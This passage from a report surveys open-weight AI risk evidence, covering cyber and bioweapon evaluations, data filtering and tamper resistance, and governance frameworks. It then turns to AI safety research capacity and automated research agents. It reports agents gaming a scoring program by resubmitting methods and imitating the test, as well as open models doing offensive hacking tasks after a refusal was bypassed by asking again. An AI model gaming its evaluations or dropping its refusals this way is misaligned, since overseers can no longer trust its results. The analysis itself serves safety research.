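NTIA's plan depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Closed models can serve as an early warning, but only if the government has time to react. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

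### How long the runway is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far open models lag behind closed ones using an index that combines many tests. If a closed model first reaches a given score in January and an open model reaches it in May, the lag is four months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which was about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. On this measure, open models have stayed close behind closed ones but have not been steadily catching up.

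The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for a test in which models examine photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models, because their developers can train them for tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure of about four months, the true lag would be closer to eight. But private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

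In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used other people's data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). It has since published its own measurements of the gap in hacking, where a delay of a few months matters to the people who repair vulnerable systems.

#### Four to seven months in cyber tests

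AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest were for technically minded beginners, and the eight hardest normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

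The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Each model made ten attempts to carry out a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on the short tasks | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 |
| Age gap on the short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
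| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Below Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one full run on the network | $46 | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking appears to have shortened. The models' safeguards did little to stop the testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually did it when asked again.

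AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its networks also had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, so a good score does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

The gap could also widen again. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro came close to matching them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models.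 Kimi K3 also helped with offensive work without refusing.

These results weaken part of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Attackers can now get a cheap, capable assistant that nobody monitors. Defenders can use it too, and those with access to the best closed models have a few months' head start. Whether this keeps the added risk low depends on how quickly organisations repair their systems, which tests of models can't measure.

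### Evidence on biological weapons

Seger and colleagues worried most about biological weapons, but the evidence for that risk is much less clear than for sexual images or hacking. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding dangerous information. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

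Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the resulting model generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to advance the state of the art substantially. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

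This was close to what Seger and colleagues had asked for, since OpenAI tested what the model could be made to do rather than how it behaved on release. Outside experts reviewed the method. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison with o3 is useful only if o3 was itself safe. The test also could not cover techniques that might be invented later, when the weights will still be in circulation.

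In February 2026, the research group Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the first large randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Some were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

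| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first amounts to about four people against five, so the trial could only have detected a very large effect on the whole sequence. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

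The trial is reassuring about complete beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists or newer models. If open models lag by four to eight months, they would have reached the general level of those mid-2025 systems by early 2026. Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Some of those protections, such as monitoring users in real time, don't work on a model that people run themselves.

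### Building safeguards into the weights

Developers of open models therefore need safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded. The most promising so far is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must train the model on it, which is much harder than overcoming a refusal.

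In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with about 7 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A quick check flagged suspicious documents and a more careful one examined them. This filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models did well on unrelated tasks but poorly on tests of the filtered subject. They also resisted attempts to teach them that subject through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

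Filtering dangerous documents out of a collection also removes harmless ones. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that classifies 99% of each kind correctly would remove 99,000 dangerous documents and miss 1,000. It would also remove about 10 million harmless ones, many of them probably about ordinary biology or medicine. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous documents but remove even more useful ones.

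Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole areas of technical knowledge. It does much less to stop a model from producing insults, because a model can learn such simple behaviour almost anywhere. It is also hard to apply to hacking, since attacking a program takes nearly the same knowledge as protecting it. Results also depend on the details of the filtering, and it didn't work when OpenAI's researchers tried it with gpt-oss. A model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it that someone supplies with a question.

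Stability AI removed most explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Many users complained about the results and stayed with the earlier, unfiltered version, which they already had, and this limited the protection the filter could offer. The company loosened the filter within weeks.

The other main approach, tamper resistance, is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In one version, developers imitate an attacker during training. They make a trial copy, train it towards the harmful behaviour, measure how far it gets, and adjust the original so that the next attempt makes less progress. They repeat this many times while checking that the model still does ordinary work well. Related "unlearning" methods are meant to erase dangerous knowledge.

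Neither has held up well. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed unlearning with very little further training, which suggests that the methods mostly hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Other researchers found that some defences had looked strong only because their inventors tested them against too narrow a range of attacks, much as CleverHans users had overestimated their image networks. Casper and colleagues don't expect any safeguard to withstand unlimited retraining. The realistic aim is to make the retraining so slow and expensive that most people give up. That could still be worthwhile for biological weapons, where few people have the necessary skills, but it does little to stop people from downloading a version that someone else has already modified.

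### Where people stood in 2026

By 2026, many researchers in the dispute favoured deciding access model by model. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposed releasing models in tiers according to how safe their developers could show them to be. They complained that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Casper and colleagues, who include Seger and some of Kapoor's co-authors, listed 16 unsolved technical problems and asked developers to be more open about their tests and safety methods.

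The most detailed proposal came from China. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, together with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk would remain acceptable even if people modified the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer releases the model in stages or restricts who can use it.
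- **Red:** the model crosses a line on a danger such as biological weapons or hacking, so the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because developers can't step in after releasing an open model. They also consider how well society could cope, so the same model might be acceptable one year and not another. Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company announced that selected security partners would test the model first, with wider access and an API to follow. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

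A company that was releasing some of the world's strongest open models has thus accepted in writing that some models should stay closed. But the framework is voluntary and relies on an overall judgement rather than a fixed test for each factor, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company has followed it. It also leaves out the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights increase it. Beren Millidge would presumably want that danger included, since his defence of open models depended on their being unable to run independently of their users.

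Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for safety research, as one of several reports that call for urgent work on these risks without giving up the benefits of openness. Its priorities for open models include better data filtering, tests of what a model can do after malicious retraining, and ways to trace modified copies. Since prevention will sometimes fail, it also puts more emphasis than before on helping society withstand misuse.

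Some companies also have a commercial interest in openness. In July 2026, Nvidia announced an Open Secure AI Alliance of companies, and Tse and colleagues cite the announcement for the argument that defenders benefit from models they can inspect and run themselves. The argument has merit, but Nvidia also sells the chips people would use to run those models.

Governments have mostly avoided restricting open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly to compete with China. China's rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models and focus on content, privacy and intellectual property. Its cybersecurity standards committee has also asked developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses. Britain tests models through AISI but has no law specific to open weights.

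The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but not if they pose what it calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, over 30 times as many as GPT-3. Their developers have to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments to the Act also ban certain AI-generated intimate images, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban fits the marginal-risk analysis fairly well, because it targets the harm with the strongest evidence and leaves most open models alone. It will be easier to enforce against companies that sell "undressing" apps than against people who run old copies of Stable Diffusion at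 home.

### Rules on models and rules on libraries

None of these measures restricts TensorFlow or PyTorch. The AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, including some open ones, but treats libraries differently. Companies that build high-risk AI systems can't demand the same technical information from people who publish free tools and components, including libraries, as they can from commercial suppliers. This exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

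American export law has made a similar distinction. Source code that anyone can download generally falls outside the export rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. Published weights were exempt, and the Trump administration dropped the whole rule in May before companies had to comply. NTIA had mentioned export law as one possible way to restrict open weights if the evidence justified it.

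There are good practical reasons not to restrict libraries. A model may contain dangerous knowledge that took millions of dollars to acquire, whereas PyTorch contains general routines for arithmetic and training. Much the same code can train a network to sort cucumbers or to make deepfakes, so a rule could not block the second use without blocking the first. The marginal-risk test also supports leaving libraries unrestricted, because anyone who lost access to one could use another or an old copy.

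Some software is harder to classify. A program such as FakeApp combines a library with everything a beginner needs for one harmful purpose, and lawmakers can ban the program without banning the library. Hugging Face maintains the Transformers library and also hosts other people's models, so a rule about dangerous weights could require it to remove a model without restricting the library. A safety researcher would still have the code but might have to apply for access to the model.

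## Who works on AI safety in 2026 and what still keeps people out

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so estimates of their number come from lists of organisations or from published papers. Both kinds of estimate have risen quickly since 2022. Most of the growth in papers has come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. The remaining barriers are mostly a lack of compute, access to closed models, funding and mentoring.

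### Counting people and papers

In 2025 a forum user estimated that technical AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 people worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. He found 70 technical organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

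Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of a Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed people did relevant work. Only two of the list's technical entries are individuals rather than organisations, so it leaves out nearly all independent researchers, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that.

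A broader count from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A small team used a language model to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
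| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the conferences grew more than fourfold, so safety's share of conference papers grew 25-fold. Interpretability was the largest subject over the whole period, with 657 papers. Only nine papers were about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its overseers. The exact totals depend on how the language model separated safety from neighbouring subjects such as hallucination and fairness. Some of the growth may also come from researchers who now call their robustness work safety because the subject has become more respectable.

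The team then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, AI companies, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, about 16% did (150 of the 954 papers the team could retrieve). The team thinks its search missed around a tenth of the links, which would raise the 2026 number to roughly 167 and still leave nearly 800 papers from people with no visible tie to anything on the list.

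Most of these people are probably not hobbyists. The count doesn't distinguish between a professor with ten doctoral students and someone working alone in the evenings if neither paper has a link to a listed organisation. But a paper for one of these conferences usually takes months, and people without an academic post have less reason to write one. Many of them publish on forums instead, and the count excludes forum posts.

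Neither count isolates the effect of free software. TensorFlow and PyTorch were already free in 2019, when the conferences accepted nine safety papers, so the libraries alone can't explain why the share stayed below 2% until 2023 and then nearly tripled in a year. By then, chatbots had made the subject seem more urgent, and capable open-weight models and more funding were available. Isolating the libraries' effect would require comparing today's researchers with similar people who had to write their own gradient code, and no such group exists. The libraries were probably necessary for most of this work, but other factors determined how fast it grew.

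### Training programmes and grants

For a newcomer who can already program, the most direct way into the field is a fellowship with a mentor. The best-known programme is MATS, which was listed as an affiliation on Cunningham and colleagues' paper about sparse autoencoders. Fellows work with a researcher from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or from a non-profit or government institute. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). MATS then moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). It also welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning if they reason well and show promise.

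The programme removes several barriers. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 for compute. At $2 an hour per H100, the compute budget pays for 12,000 hours on one H100, or 1,000 hours on the twelve that Llama 3.1 405B needs at full precision. That is enough to study almost any open model for a few weeks. MATS's *Winter 2026* also describes funded extensions of 6 to 12 months after the main programme. Roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one in recent cohorts received it.

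MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished its program before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It had 527 alumni by mid-2026, so if that share holds for all of them, almost 400 are in the field. That is many compared with the estimated 600 technical staff a year earlier. But MATS chooses people who already want to do this work, and some of them would have entered the field without it. A fairer test of the program's effect would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

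Location is a barrier too. MATS prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or London and allows remote participation only for exceptional candidates. It pays for travel and, where necessary, a US visa, which helps people from poorer countries but not those who can't leave a job or a family for ten weeks. Most organisations on the 2025 list are in the United States or Britain. The list exaggerates the imbalance because it misses Chinese groups. Researchers in China contributed to 38% of the papers in the CSET study of open models.

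Outside such programmes, someone who wants to do independent research usually needs a grant. The acknowledgments in the conference papers suggest that few philanthropic funders pay for much of this research. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, appears in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. The Long-Term Future Fund often supports individuals, who may publish on forums instead, so its share of funding across the whole field is probably larger. Still, a newcomer whose idea doesn't appeal to Open Philanthropy has few other funders of that size to try.

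Small grants can achieve a lot when the research is cheap. A small grant from the training organisation BlueDot funded the conference count, which needed only public abstracts and an inexpensive language model.

### How much memory a model needs

Someone who wants to study a model's internals has to fit its weights into memory:

memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion weights and would need about 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision.

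| Weights | Memory at 16 bits | H100s to hold it | Rent per hour | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | $2 | 3.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | $4 | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 | $50 | 500 GB |

These are minimums. Twenty-five H100s hold exactly 2 terabytes, which leaves no room for the text the model is working on. At $25,000 each, they would cost $625,000. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need a different part.

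Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, but a trillion-weight model would still need seven H100s. Rounding the weights also changes the network slightly. That rarely matters for chatbot use, but an interpretability researcher has to check that a finding isn't an effect of the rounding.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. Training a 7-billion-weight model with the optimiser and four-byte numbers that Connor Leahy began with in 2019 would take 112 gigabytes, more than one H100 has. Methods such as LoRA avoid most of the extra memory use, so an independent researcher can fine-tune a model of that size cheaply. A trillion-weight model may be free to download but still need more hardware than the researcher can afford.

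### Scientists mostly use small models

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers lag behind model builders. They collected 522,248 papers that cited any of 1,629 pretrained models, and used a language model to read the sentences around each citation. This let them separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned it. Counting citations alone would have overstated use by 160% over the previous five years.

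In 2015, the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average new model, because many scientists had adopted image networks that were big for their time. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used. Nearly three quarters of the models scientists used that year had fewer than a billion weights, while nearly three quarters of the new models had at least a billion. Scientists also tended to choose models that were at least three years old.

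Of the models they used since 2019, 78% had open weights. They adapted open models to their own purposes in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. But between 2020 and 2023, use of closed models grew by 423% a year, though from a small base, while use of open models grew by 24% a year.

Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty kept scientists away from larger models. They also found that papers using models ten times as large received about 1.2 times as many citations. Neither point proves that larger models would have improved the scientists' work. A biologist who counts cells in photographs may need nothing bigger than an old image network, and well-funded groups, which can afford larger models, may attract more citations whatever model they use.

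The study covers all the sciences, of which safety research is a tiny part. The gap probably does more harm in safety research, because some of the behaviour safety researchers study barely appears in small models. The earlier studies of the compute divide looked at who could train large models, but this one suggests that many researchers can't even use them.

### Access to closed models

Researchers studying a closed model have trouble getting more than ordinary customer access, though they don't need the memory to run it because the developer does that. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) described companies' decisions about access as ad hoc, opaque and short of evidence. For example, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for deciding whom to trust.

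Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a grid. Its rows would list groups such as governments, trusted auditors, the research community and the public, and its columns would list kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. For each combination, the company would say whether the evidence supported access, weighed against it or was insufficient to decide. Researchers could then see which access to apply for and could challenge a refusal. The grid would not necessarily help people without an institution, because a company finds it easier to vouch for a university than for an unknown person with a good idea.

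OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered outside researchers free API credits, which make evaluations cheaper but don't provide deeper access.

Outsiders also lack information about how people use the models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what companies keep private, including conversation logs, reports of safety incidents and the results of internal tests. Even a full copy of the weights would not contain these. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it needs records of real conversations over months.

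Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when AI is in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. Lack of data is a likely reason for the neglect, but universities may also have found other subjects more interesting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. The study left out everyone outside these eleven institutions, so it doesn't measure how much independent researchers contribute.

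To close the gap, Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers standardised access to usage data, with legal protection for those who share it. This data is harder to share than a model because it contains other people's private conversations.

### Shared computers

A shared facility can spread the cost of memory over many users. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs nnsight experiments, is the closest fit for interpretability research. If 50 researchers each need a 405-billion-weight model for an hour a day, separate rentals at $24 an hour would cost $1,200 a day. One copy running around the clock costs $576 a day and may be able to serve several people at once. However, users can only run models that NDIF chooses to offer and whose developers allow outsiders to host them.

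Governments have built larger and more general facilities. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and other help from public agencies and companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025 with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, about five times as many as the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3. Machines like these could support the training experiments that almost no university can afford alone.

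Safety researchers compete for computing time from public schemes with researchers in climate science, medicine and other fields. These schemes also generally expect applicants to belong to a university, company or other recognised organisation. They can narrow the gap between universities and AI companies, but they do little for people who work alone, who may do better with a few hundred dollars for rented GPUs.

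### Coding agents as research assistants

Coding agents are AI systems that write programs, run them and fix the errors with little supervision. They might lower the skill barrier much as automatic differentiation did, by taking over work that once required training. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much of a research project these agents can handle and got very different results.

#### Two open-ended projects

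In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personalities language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training set. The original researchers knew the questions thoroughly, and the agents couldn't look up the answers.

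Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits and a separate budget for GPUs. It could search the web, rent machines, start helper agents and send drafts to automated reviewers. The original researchers graded the finished papers on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. It later gave the agents an extra day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

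The agents failed at choosing what to do. They started with sensible ideas, tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their API credits unspent. Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

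Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. Stronger models have appeared since, and the team plans to test some of them.

#### Ten problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more clearly defined job. For each of ten faults, such as deception or flattering the user, five agents looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. The models had between about 2 and 7 billion weights. Each attempt could use one GPU for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests:

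share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one of two tests and 2% on the other, the ordinary average is 26%, but the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02), or 10%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

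The best methods reduced all ten faults and worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas, after about six hours on average. Five agents cost about $128 in API fees over that time, while eight hours of a researcher's work cost $1,200. But the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Two of the three people who wrote the paper are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model the agents used.

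A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases, they built training data that imitated the test. None of the final methods came from a confirmed attempt to cheat, though the monitor may have missed some attempts.

Outsiders could repeat much of this work. The code is public, the small models are open, and a full 48-hour run with five agents costs $960 in API fees. Five GPUs for the same time would add about $480 at the H100 price, and somewhat more for the newer chips in the study. In another experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its safety score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Only Anthropic could run that experiment, because nobody else had the early version.

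#### What this means for newcomers

The studies' findings are fairly consistent. Agents did well when they could use a score to check whether they were improving, and badly when they had to judge for themselves. A newcomer with a clear measure and a small model can now delegate most of the programming. But someone has to choose the measure and notice when a result is bad despite a good score, and beginners are the least likely to have the experience to do this.

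Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither human experts nor other agents detect. They worry that a company might then trust an unsafe system. A researcher working alone faces a smaller version of this problem, having no colleague to question a result that looks finished. Agents may therefore make good mentors more valuable, even as they make programming skill less so.

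They also help people with bad intentions. An agent that can search for training methods that make a model refuse harmful requests could probably also search for methods that make it comply.

### Dependence on a few hosts

Most of this research relies on a few services to store code, run experiments and share weights. Hugging Face is the most important of these for open models. In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said it had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users.

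Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia has reason to keep that promise, since free models create demand for GPUs, but it could still favour its own products in less obvious ways. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that commenters worry models on the site might come to run fastest on Nvidia hardware. Rival chip makers, who use the site to test and distribute their own tools, may also become less willing to rely on it. Slower support would hurt researchers who use cheaper cards from other companies.

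American competition officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also looked at Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

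Huang resigned in November, before the deal closed. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep fighting for open-source AI whoever runs Nvidia. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

If Hugging Face changed its rules, researchers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, and other hosts could offer copies where the licences allow it. Moving would still be disruptive, because thousands of programs fetch models from the site automatically. Large collections, such as Pythia's checkpoints, are also too big for many hobbyists to copy.

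Coding agents create a similar dependence on the companies behind closed models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. A researcher who had built a project around using OpenAI's models in Cursor would have had about two months to find a replacement.
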